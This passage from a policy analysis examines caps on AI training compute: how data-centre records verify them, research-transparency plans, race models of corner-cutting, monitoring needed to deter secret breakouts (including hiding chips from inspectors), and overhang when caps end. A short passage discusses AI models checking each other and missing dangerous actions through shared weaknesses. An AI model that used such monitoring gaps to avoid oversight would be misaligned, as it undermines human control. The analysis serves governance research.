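The owner of a data center can show that it hasn't done an oversized training run by accounting for enough of its chips' time that the rest would be too little for one. A site with 10,000 H100s that do useful work 40% of the time can perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations a year. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the owner would have to account for only about a fifth of the chips' time, compared with more than 99% under a cap of 10^24. Lowering the cap therefore makes verification much more demanding, and the records would have to cover many sites together.

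Scher and Thiergart say that most of the mechanisms they examined need years of development, but think that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly finds that controls built into chips are feasible in principle but unevenly mature. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also describes workable approaches, and expects the worst political problems to involve mobile devices in sensitive fields such as weapons. A cap on training mostly avoids that problem, since large training runs take place in fixed data centres.

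Military data centres are harder to monitor, because governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors in. Scher and colleagues would use more automated checks and allow less physical access at these sites, though other states might consider that unfair. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

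Registration need not reduce the number of developers. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, and owners whose small clusters had to move could still use them remotely. Even developers in countries outside the treaty, which would normally be unable to buy AI chips, could rent monitored chips in member states. But Barnett also wants governments to limit direct sales to small buyers and steer those buyers towards cloud services, which would make small developers even more dependent on the large companies that rent out chips.

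### Making the research public

The AI Futures Project's plan for a US-China agreement treats convergence as a benefit. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries. Its most radical element is "total research transparency", which the *AI 2040 transparency plan* describes in detail.

Companies would do all frontier research in data centres that both governments monitor. Code, experiments and training methods would be open to the public, while model weights and some data would stay inside. To protect the weights, the plan limits the total data leaving a site to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a few megabytes of code would take seconds to send, but a one-terabyte model would take nearly 12 days, even using the whole connection. Anyone could rent chips at the site and run experiments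 on the latest models, with the same access as the company's own researchers.

The plan compares this with two more secretive arrangements and gives rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each. The last column applies those guesses to X and Y. With no borrowing at all, X's methods were 9.5 times as efficient as Y's after three years. The column assumes that whatever leaks reaches the other developer at once and that everything else stays private:

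| Arrangement | Share of progress that leaks | X's advantage after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Research is public | 67% | 2.1 |
| Researchers work in a secure site but may come and go | 47% | 3.3 |
| Researchers stay in the site and cannot communicate with outsiders | 14% | 6.9 |

Even full transparency leaves X somewhat ahead, because part of its progress comes from large datasets that it could keep private.

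Publication would also make entering the market cheaper. A developer that could copy everyone else's methods might rent chips for one 100-day run instead of a whole year. At a cap of 10^27 FLOP, that would cut its yearly bill from about $7 billion to $2 billion. In the earlier market formula, with $100 billion of revenue and a 10% margin, the market would then have room for five developers instead of one. They would need some way to share the cost of research, since a company that paid for experiments would be giving the results away.

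The AI Futures Project welcomes that last effect. If rivals see every discovery immediately, companies have less reason to race for new methods, so progress slows and the cap lasts longer. Transparency would also make the other rules easier to check. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by an employee of the evaluation group METR, describes how hard it is to assess companies from outside. METR had to justify each question in advance and then wait months while companies decided what it could publish. With open research, rival companies and academics could look for violations themselves.

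The same essay acknowledges that companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Secret projects outside the agreement would also benefit, which the plan accepts because it treats bad regulation as a greater danger than secret projects. The AI Futures Project does not recommend full transparency for the United States acting alone, since China would gain the methods without accepting any limits in return. Full transparency would do more than the other remedies to equalize developers' methods, so the leading companies would probably oppose it.

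### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett argued that governments might decide to restrain AI only after they had lost the ability to do so. Chips could spread too widely to track, or methods could improve until small clusters were enough to train dangerous models. Someone could also train a dangerous model before any limit existed, and governments would then have to control everyone able to run it. Economies could become so dependent on AI, or relations between the United States and China so bad, that no agreement was possible.

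Barnett thinks governments could reverse some of these changes. States that refuse inspection may later accept it, and the political influence of AI companies may decline. Chips that have spread widely would be difficult to recover, and a published model almost impossible. Since nobody can say in advance which chip sale or training run would be one too many, he recommends that governments act early by tracking chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated in a few places and developing ways to monitor data centres. None of these steps requires them to halt AI development now.

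The argument applies to governments that want strong assurance that nobody is training a dangerous model. It matters much less to those that would rely on legal liability or on companies' own safety reports. It also assumes that training will continue to need far more hardware than running a finished model.

felipecalerof describes a danger in preparing early, which is that a government with the power to slow AI may use it when something else would work better. That is a stronger objection to building powers of enforcement than to counting chips. Levelling makes the timing harder still. Barnett expects agreement to become more difficult as AI development spreads to more countries, because more of them would have to consent. If a cap let followers in a dozen countries catch up, governments that later wanted to lower it would need the support of all twelve.

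## Whether near-equal developers race harder

If a cap left nine or seventeen developers with almost equal models, each could gain a lot from a small lead. They might race harder than one leader and a few distant followers would, depending on what they compete for and what a lead is worth. Economists have studied a similar question about limits on political spending.

### How a limit on bids can raise total spending

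In *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998), Che and Gale imagine two lobbyists who want the same government contract. The politician gives it to whoever spends more, and the loser doesn't get their money back. Economists call this an all-pay auction, and Che and Gale note that research and development contests can work the same way.

Suppose the contract is worth 10 to the stronger lobbyist and 6 to the weaker one. Without a cap, both vary their bids unpredictably, and the weaker lobbyist, expecting to lose, bids nothing 40% of the time. On average the stronger one spends 3 and the weaker one 1.8. If v₁ and v₂ are the two values, expected total spending is

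v₂(v₁ + v₂) / 2v₁ = 6 × 16 / 20 = 4.8

With a cap of 2.9, both lobbyists bid 2.9. The weaker one now has an even chance of winning a contract worth 6, so bidding earns it 0.1 on average. The stronger one would like to bid more, but the cap prevents it. Total spending rises to 5.8.

| Cap on each bid | Expected total spending | Chance that the stronger side wins |
|---|---|---|
| None, or anything above 3 | 4.8 | 70% |
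| 2.9 | 5.8 | 50% |
| 2.4 | 4.8 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% |

So with two lobbyists, a cap raises spending only if it is set between 2.4 and 3. A cap can also bring in new competitors. A third lobbyist who values the contract at 5 bids nothing without a cap, but with a cap of 1.65, all three bid the maximum and spend 4.95 in total. Drazen, Lamo and Stratmann reach a similar conclusion from a bargaining model in *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation*. They find that a moderate cap increases the number of lobbies and may increase their total contributions.

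Other economists have found that the result does not hold under all assumptions. Pastine and Pastine, in *Politician Preferences and Caps on Political Lobbying*, let the politician favour one side from the start. Once a cap binds in their model, tightening it always lowers total spending. In *Bid Caps in Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2016), a cap always lowers the total when there are many contestants and many prizes and costs rise in proportion to bids. A slightly lower cap can suddenly bring the weaker of two lobbyists back in, but no such jump occurs in a large contest because everyone faces nearly the same competition. Seventeen developers at a cap of 10^26 FLOP look more like this large contest than like two lobbyists. But Olszewski and Siegel also find that a cap can raise the total if each extra unit costs more than the last, which may be true of chips in a shortage.

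### Caps that leave another way to compete

Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), commenting on *Caps on Political Lobbying*, pointed out that people usually find a way past a cap. The University of Oregon obeyed strict rules on recruiting athletes but spent $3 million on a locker room for its American football team. If both sides can exceed a cap at the same extra cost, whoever is willing to bear the higher total cost still wins. In the example above, the capped kind of spending would fall, but expected total costs would remain at 4.8 and the stronger side would still win 70% of the time.

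In a reply, Che and Gale (2006) showed that this depends on the two sides having equal costs. If the stronger side can make any given bid for half of what it costs the weaker side, expected total costs are 2.4. If a cap raises the stronger side's costs to three quarters of the weaker side's, the total rises to 3.6 because the contest is closer. A cap can have this effect when the stronger side relies more heavily on the capped input, even though both sides can still use other inputs.

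A cap on single training runs resembles these leaky caps, because developers can still compete through experiments, data and the computation used to produce answers. They can easily move hardware between these uses. Gan, writing on how companies should fund safety research, quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal work. One leading company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If a cap made final runs smaller, that company could use the spare chips for experiments. If its lead had depended on very large runs, the cap would also narrow that lead, and Che and Gale's reply suggests that the closer contest would raise developers' total spending.

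Their original result applies less well. At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10^27 FLOP costs $1.9 billion. If two developers valued leadership in the ratio of 10 to 6, a cap at that size would raise spending on final runs only if leadership were worth between $3.8 billion and $4.75 billion to the weaker one. Leadership is probably worth much more than that, in which case the cap would reduce spending on final runs.

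The lobbying models also leave out the risk that matters most to supporters of a cap, which is an accident. Extra spending by a lobbyist harms nobody, but an AI company that spends more on speed may spend less on safety, and a resulting accident could hurt everyone.

### Close races and corner-cutting

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The teams all have the same level of enmity, e, which measures how much they mind losing. It is 0 if a team doesn't care who succeeds and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

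When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the strongest team's safety depends only on its lead over the second team, Δ:

s = Δ / e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that won't tempt the second team to cut corners and overtake it. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the risk is 90%. Two exactly equal teams would take no precautions.

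More teams usually make the race more dangerous, partly because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. With enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. But if each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters much more than skipping precautions, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams skip precautions then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

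Levelling looks bad on this model, because a cap removes differences in training compute and so shrinks Δ. But the model assumes that the first team to succeed takes everything, and that a team can always gain ground by giving up safety. Under a cap, a company that skipped safety tests could still release its model sooner or put more chips into experiments, but it couldn't use the savings for a larger final training run.

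Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the best performer always wins. Their model includes a parameter, decisiveness, that sets how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1, and 88% of the time when it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Unless the race is highly decisive, the reduction in competition between distant states is the larger effect on average, so races are safer when states know one another's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

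In this model, a cap would add to the danger by making close races more common. But it might also make each race less decisive, since no developer could turn a small lead into a much larger training run. AI systems that speed up research would weaken this second effect if a slightly better model let its developer pull steadily further ahead.

Followers who remain behind can be dangerous too. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that can either use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are bitter rivals and the follower is fairly capable, it gambles on an unsafe version because it can't win otherwise. The shared risk then falls if the follower catches up. If the rivalry is milder, or the follower is so far behind that gambling would hardly help, the follower holds back, and catching up raises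 the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also found that falling behind led to unsafe choices. However, this finding came from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, and unsafe choices put only the player who made them at risk.

The draft by Stafford and colleagues probably describes China and the United States better than it describes OpenAI and Anthropic, which are closer together and less hostile. The same cap could therefore make one rivalry safer by giving a capable follower a legal way to catch up, but make another more dangerous by removing the leader's margin.

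### More developers competing for one prize

Adding developers changes the incentives even if they are all equally capable. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In this model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, more goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

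When the number of firms passes a certain point, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. As Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026), a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. But when there are few firms, it may also make the outcome safer, because they can invest more in both speed and safety. A policy that took resources away from three cautious leaders could therefore make the outcome less safe. A cap on each training run does not take money or chips from anyone, but it changes where a company can usefully spend them, and safety research is one option.

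*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar race. The race begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed share of its compute to making models more capable, 5% to safety, and the rest to serving customers. A catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's future profits. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize, and developers that finish earlier are more likely to win it. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

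Slowing down by a month gives safety research more time, which reduces the accumulated risk by some amount. A developer accepts the delay only if that reduction is at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, κ is how strongly the prize depends on finishing early, and π is the prize as a fraction of the industry's total value at the end. The first term contains N because each developer counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. The second is the gain from taking the prize away from rivals. With three developers, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the two terms are 0.75% and 7.5%, or about 8.3% together.

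If a common rule set the same research share for every developer, none could gain on a rival by speeding up. The developers would then accept any delay that reduced risk by 0.25% a month. If they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximizes their joint profits, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%.

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also chose κ so that three racing developers would put half their compute into capability research. The model therefore can't show that companies race this fast. It estimates how much they would slow down if their incentives changed, and the estimate is extreme, with capability research getting 0.06% of compute under the common rule. A company with the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s would use about 1,000 of them for capability research.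 If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the best share would be 7.7% and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

Gan then varies the number of developers. The last column here applies the formula with κ cut in half:

| Developers | Risk reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Compute for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe | Risk reduction needed if a head start counts half as much |
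|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 | 53% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 | 81% | 5.8% |

When there are four developers, they already put everything except the 5% reserved for safety into capability research, so a fifth developer cannot make them go faster. On these numbers, most of the harm from extra competitors comes early. Going from two developers to four matters a great deal more than going from nine to seventeen, which has almost no effect.

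These calculations assume that the total danger at any given research share doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each developer instead adds its own danger, research shares can fall as developers join, but total risk still rises in Gan's examples with up to five developers. Gan gives each newcomer its own compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool. A real cap would fall between the two cases, because some followers would buy new chips and others would rent chips that leaders might otherwise have used.

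One developer's caution achieves little by itself in Gan's model. If one of three developers slows to the share the common rule would set, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a credible promise to slow down would persuade competitors to follow. Rules that don't limit speed, such as the White House Accord, do not slow the race in Gan's model.

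The common rule that Gan studies also limits experiments, which a cap on each training run does not. Developers at the cap could still put half their compute into research and race almost as before. A ration on research compute would be much closer to Gan's rule.

### Sharing findings instead of limiting research

Gan finds one other way to reach the 69-month pace, and it requires no limit on research. If every developer immediately publishes each discovery about making models more capable, both reasons for going too fast disappear. Nobody gains a head start, because all developers advance together. Each developer also bears the full danger of its own discoveries, because they make its own models more capable along with everyone else's.

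In the main case, removing the prize for speed while developers keep their findings private closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. The race then takes 55 months, with a 12% chance of catastrophe. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, removing the prize closes only 69% of the gap.

In practice, publication would fall short of this ideal. If findings came out six months late, a developer would still have a six-month head start, which multiplies its odds of beating a rival by about 1.6. Companies might also keep their best work private, and foreign competitors outside the arrangement could use whatever the companies published. Gan leaves those competitors out of the model.

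In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams are safest when none of them knows how capable any team is. Sharing methods has a different effect from sharing that information. Learning that a rival is close behind gives a company a reason to hurry, while receiving the rival's methods removes the advantage of having hurried. If companies behave as they do in this model, regularly reporting each company's progress while withholding its methods could therefore be the worst combination.

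### The case for parity

Supporters of levelling can argue first that a cap removes a large part of the prize. Today a company may win customers by being first to train a model ten times larger than anyone else's, which a cap would prevent. If better methods spread within months, a lead in methods would be worth less than a lead in compute is now. Several equally good models would also push prices down, leaving less profit to compete for. Gan's model is very sensitive to both changes. With three developers, halving the value of a head start cuts the research share from 50% to 8% and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Halving the prize's share of industry value has almost the same effect.

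A cap would also increase the number of developers, which could make them race harder. Under Gan's formula, if two developers became four and the value of a head start halved, the risk reduction that a developer needs before accepting a month's delay would rise from 5.0% to 5.8%, so they would race slightly harder. If two became nine, it would be 9.8%. A head start also might not lose value, because a small improvement can win over many customers at once when products are almost identical. Doubling the value of a head start puts three developers at the 95% limit. Developers are more likely to race less hard where customers find it difficult to switch.

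Parity might also make losing less frightening. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive military advantage has a strong reason to take risks. If several countries had similar AI, none could dominate the others, and coming second would be easier to accept. The AI Futures Project counts this spread of power among the benefits of its plan for a US-China agreement. In the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, safety is the lead divided by enmity, so parity helps only if enmity falls by a larger factor than the lead does. If the lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1 and enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, safety drops from 0.4 to 0.2. But formulas like this probably overstate the importance of small leads, because they assume that the winner takes all, which parity is supposed to prevent.

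Equal rivals may even find it easier to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety. In one possible outcome, a firm that is behind races to catch up. Once the two are level at the safety limit, both advance only as fast as safety does, because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will too.

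Whether that restraint benefits the firms depends on the risk of disaster. Suppose both firms' profits would grow 10% a year if they raced at full speed, and safety research advances half as fast as the firms could. Racing is then worse for both than restraint if it carries an effective risk of disaster above 5% a year. If safety research advances nine tenths as fast, the threshold falls to 1%. When the risk is low, the firms always race. When it is high, racing forever is no longer a stable outcome. In between, either racing or restraint can last, and a cap might help by giving the firms an obvious place to stop.

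Restraint also depends on what the firms can see. If a firm can hide its latest capabilities until release, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes a secret breakout more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh's result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues, whose teams choose their safety level once and cannot punish a rival later. Companies that release a new model every few months are more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, but that analysis covers only two firms. With seventeen, the others would have to notice which one had sped up, and a single reckless firm could undo everyone else's restraint.

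Several independent AI systems could check one another. A company could use a rival's model to search its own model for hidden flaws, or a government could compare advice from five models made by different developers. If three systems each miss 20% of dangerous actions, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss only 0.8%. But if 10% of dangerous actions exploit a weakness that all three share, adding a fourth or fifth system with the same weakness will not catch them. Distillation makes shared weaknesses more likely, because a model trained on another's answers can pick up its errors. A cap that let followers catch up mainly by imitating one leader would produce many similar models and little independent checking.

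Having more developers also creates more places where something can go wrong. If each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9% with nine developers and 16% with seventeen. Nine developers would be as safe as one only if checking each other prevented nearly 90% of those disasters.

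## Cheating, and what happens when the cap is lifted

Suppose a cap has left several developers with almost equal models, as the levelling argument predicts. One of them could still pull ahead by breaking out, which means advancing past the agreed limit, usually in secret. The cap could also end, and every developer could then train as large a model as its chips allowed.

### What it takes to deter a breakout

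In the study that supplied the catch-up formula, Gan also models an agreement between two rival countries. Both promise to stop making their AI more capable, and each then decides whether to keep the promise or advance in secret. In the main example, both countries have the same payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| Both comply (C) | 2.5 |
| It advances in secret and the rival never responds (T) | 3.2 |
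| Both race (R) | 1.0 |
| It complies while the rival advances (S) | 0.6 |

Survival is worth 1 to each country, and sole strategic control is worth another 4. If both comply, they share control, worth 2 to each, with a 10% chance of catastrophe and costs of 0.2 each. Each country's expected payoff is then 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that breaks out successfully gains sole control, with a 20% chance of catastrophe and a development cost of 0.8, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, regardless of what its rival does, so both race and end up with 1.0.

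Monitoring can prevent this if it gives the rival time to respond. Let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a breakout in progress, and let w be the response window, the number of months before a response would come too late. Inspectors then catch a cheater in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The rival restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay if

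m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)]

In the example, ξ is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or about 0.383. With a window of 12 months, m has to be at least 0.032. At that value, inspectors would catch only 32% of breakouts in time, which is enough to deter cheating because a cheater risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7.

A government that miscalculated and cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which neither country would accept. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither will accept an m above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.0556. An agreement is therefore possible only if the response window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

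The threat to restart must also be believable, and here it is, because racing is worth 1.0 to the leader and waiting is worth 0.6. But in Gan's wider scenario, a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather wait than restart. Racing becomes safe enough to make the threat believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

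### Why the time to respond shrinks

Countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so each country has 16 times as much after two years. A secret programme that begins then starts from the same capability as one that begins on the first day, but it advances faster. For the earlier example of a follower six months behind, the time needed to catch a halted leader shrinks like this:

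| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

The visible gap between the two countries stays the same throughout, but after month 18.9 the monitoring needed costs more than cooperation is worth, and the agreement can no longer hold. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If a country needed two months to restart its programme after an alarm, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. If both countries promised to do the same safety research, and inspectors checked that too, it would last until month 25.5, because complying would be safer and therefore worth more.

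A hard cap on training runs would probably give countries less time than this. Gan's agreement halts capability research, whereas a cap on runs lets it continue, so a cheater would have better methods as well as more chips. Chips alone make a large difference. If a developer needs 100 days for a run at the cap and its stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, a run ten times larger would take it 1,000 days at first, but only 160 days two years later.

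A secret run also needs chips that inspectors can't find. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The group calculates that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. Breaking a cap could take much less time. A country with the equivalent of ten million H100s could hide 150,000 of them. At 40% efficiency, those chips would take about six months to finish a run of 10^27 FLOP, ten times a cap of 10^26. They would need more than five years to exceed a cap of 10^27 by the same factor.

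### Near equals have less time

The follower in the main example slows down as it catches up, because it borrows most of its progress. A follower with more research capacity of its own doesn't slow down as much. Gan keeps the follower six months behind and varies how much it borrows:

| Share of follower's progress from borrowing at the start | Months needed to catch up | Last month the agreement can hold |
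|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 0% | 6.0 | Never |
| 0%, with as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | Never |

Deterring the follower in the last row takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the one in the first. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries would need a window of only 3.4 months, so an agreement could at least begin. The agreement would last about five months by Gan's formula for such a follower.

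If the two countries have equal capability, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately, so an agreement can work only if a small lead isn't decisive. Gan measures the decisive lead as the progress a country would make in a given number of months at full speed from the start. If six months of such progress were enough, no agreement could hold. If it took nine months, an agreement could last until month 5.7, and if it took 12 months, until month 12.4.

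Levelling therefore removes the head start that gives a leader time to notice cheating and respond. But catching up also gives the follower more to lose. A follower that expects only 40% of the control in an open race gains less from avoiding it, so it has more reason to break out. With these unequal prospects and the original six-month gap, the agreement lasts only until month 2.9. If the countries became equal in capability, compute and prospects, the agreement could last until month 12.4 or could be impossible, depending on how large a lead is decisive.

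Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations, and the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, so these dates do not forecast how long a real treaty would last. The game also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps for military use. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the halted leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the final level of capability first. The finding that more chips leave less time to respond is more reliable than any of the dates.

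### More than two countries

Gan's game has only two players. A cap that left nine or seventeen developers at the same level might still approximate a two-player game if all of them were in the United States and China and each government could control its own companies. Developers in a third country would add another player and change the analysis.

If three equal countries each expected a third of the control instead of half, and everything else in Gan's example stayed the same, complying would be worth 1.9, racing 0.6, and a successful breakout still 3.2. The response window would have to be at least 14.4 months, more than double the original requirement. Restarting after an alarm would be worth no more than waiting, and less with four countries, so the threat to restart would no longer deter anyone. This extension is rough because a race among more countries would probably be more dangerous,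 which would make cooperation more valuable but restarting even less attractive.

More countries could also help by sharing information about suspicious activity. But each might leave the response to another, since restarting is expensive and the others would benefit too.

### Whether progress catches up after a cap

Even if nobody cheats, a cap may create an overhang, meaning a gain in capability that developers could make quickly if the cap were lifted. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that this leads to a burst of progress only if the cap ends suddenly or someone evades it, and only if developers can then catch up with where they would have been without it.

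A developer that stopped for two years could, at one extreme, jump straight to the model it would otherwise have had or, at the other, resume at its old pace, two years late. AI Impacts expects an outcome between these extremes, and suggests thinking about it by asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been.

A cap would still hold developers back after it was lifted. A training run of 10^28 FLOP goes better for a team that completed one of 10^27 the year before. Better models also bring in revenue, investment and researchers, so companies that had spent years under a cap might have less money and fewer researchers.

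Hardware would be a smaller obstacle. Companies would keep buying chips for experiments and customers while the cap lasted. They could also generate training data in advance and save it for later, which the AI Futures Project warns might happen in a temporary pause. Developers would probably be able to start much larger runs as soon as the cap was lifted, but would need practice to get full value from them.

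A cap could end suddenly if, for example, the law behind it expired, a court struck it down, or a government repealed it after a scare about a foreign rival. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues is meant to last until someone can build superintelligence safely, which they say could take decades, so nobody could plan for a particular end date. Past arms control agreements have varied widely in how long they lasted. START and its successor, New START, limited nuclear weapons for decades before the arrangement broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026, while the Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years.

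### How convergence can reverse

When a cap ends, the developer with the most chips can increase its training compute fastest. Take developers X and Y again, with 10^28 and 10^27 FLOP of research compute a year and a cap of 10^26 FLOP on each run. After the cap ends, each puts all its research compute into one run for 100 days. If both increase their compute 2.5-fold a year while the cap lasts, the runs would be this large:

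| When the cap ends | X's run (FLOP) | Y's run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 2.7 × 10^27 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| After two years | 1.7 × 10^28 | 1.7 × 10^27 |
| After five years | 2.7 × 10^29 | 2.7 × 10^28 |

X regains its tenfold advantage in every row, and a longer cap makes both jumps larger. Under the scaling formula, Y's loss above the floor would go from matching X's to being 43% higher in about three months. Y would need another two and a half years to build up enough chips for a run as large as X's first one. If X's methods were also 1.6 times as efficient as Y's, as they are when Y borrows from X, X's effective advantage would be 16-fold.

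The need for practice would slow X down but would not help Y much. X might begin with a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and learn from its mistakes before trying a larger one. Y could copy some of those lessons, but could not match even that first run in 100 days.

A follower that spent the capped years buying chips could have the largest stock when the cap is lifted, and so pull ahead of the developer that led before the cap. Convergence lasts beyond the cap only if chips have also become more evenly distributed, which a limit on single training runs does not ensure.

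### Lifting the cap in steps

AI Impacts suggests replacing a fixed cap with one that rises gradually, or with safety audits of training runs, so that the cap doesn't end suddenly. How quickly the cap rises determines who can keep up. Suppose it starts at 10^26 and X and Y have the chips in the first row of the table. If the cap doubled every year, Y could keep training at it indefinitely, because Y's compute more than doubles each year. If the cap rose fourfold a year, Y would fall behind after about two years, while X could keep up for seven.

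*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's plan for a US-China agreement, has both countries raise a ceiling on AI capability together, at the same rate. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and resume development towards superintelligence in 2040. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, adds that the pause could continue indefinitely if researchers still didn't know how to make superintelligence safe.

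That pause would last at least five years, far longer than the agreement in Gan's main example could hold. A fixed restart date would make cheating less useful towards the end, because a breakout that began late enough could not succeed before the pause ended. But every developer would also know exactly when to have its chips and data ready for a much larger run.

Lifting the cap gradually works badly if only one country does it. The AI Futures Project's preferred domestic rule would limit how much risk a company may create each month, perhaps to a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe. Gan finds that such a limit, applied only by the leading country, could raise the overall chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97% if the follower kept racing. The limit slows the leader most when its models are most capable, and the follower then catches up and builds a dangerous system of its own.

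### Limiting the chips themselves

Under Plan A, the world's stock of compute keeps growing while governments hold back improvements in software. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this to storing fuel near a fire. Compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and about another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed, progress that would have taken a year in 2030 might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to attempt an intelligence explosion, and anyone who broke the agreement could immediately use published techniques that governments had banned.

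These speeds are probably exaggerated. In the discussion of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on LessWrong, a commenter objected that more chips can't shorten every step. If an experiment takes a week to produce results, the researchers have to wait a week. Suppose only a tenth of a year's work is this kind of waiting. Even if everything else went 600 times as fast, the year's work would still take 37 days. That would be dangerously fast, but it would leave much more time to respond than a single day.

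Forethought would rather stop the growth in chips and let software improve slowly. This would help with both cheating and restarting. In Gan's model, the time to respond shrinks only because compute grows, so with a fixed stock of chips it would stay at 12 months or more. X and Y would also be limited to the smaller jumps in the first row of the table when the cap ended. X would still have ten times as many chips as Y, though, so preventing the reversal would require the same limit for both.

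Limiting chips would be expensive, because companies also need them to serve customers. Forethought acknowledges two further drawbacks. Software improvements leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and they may produce systems whose reasoning people can't read. But governments could allow more chips later if this approach failed, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy chips their economies depended on.

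### Threatening to destroy compute

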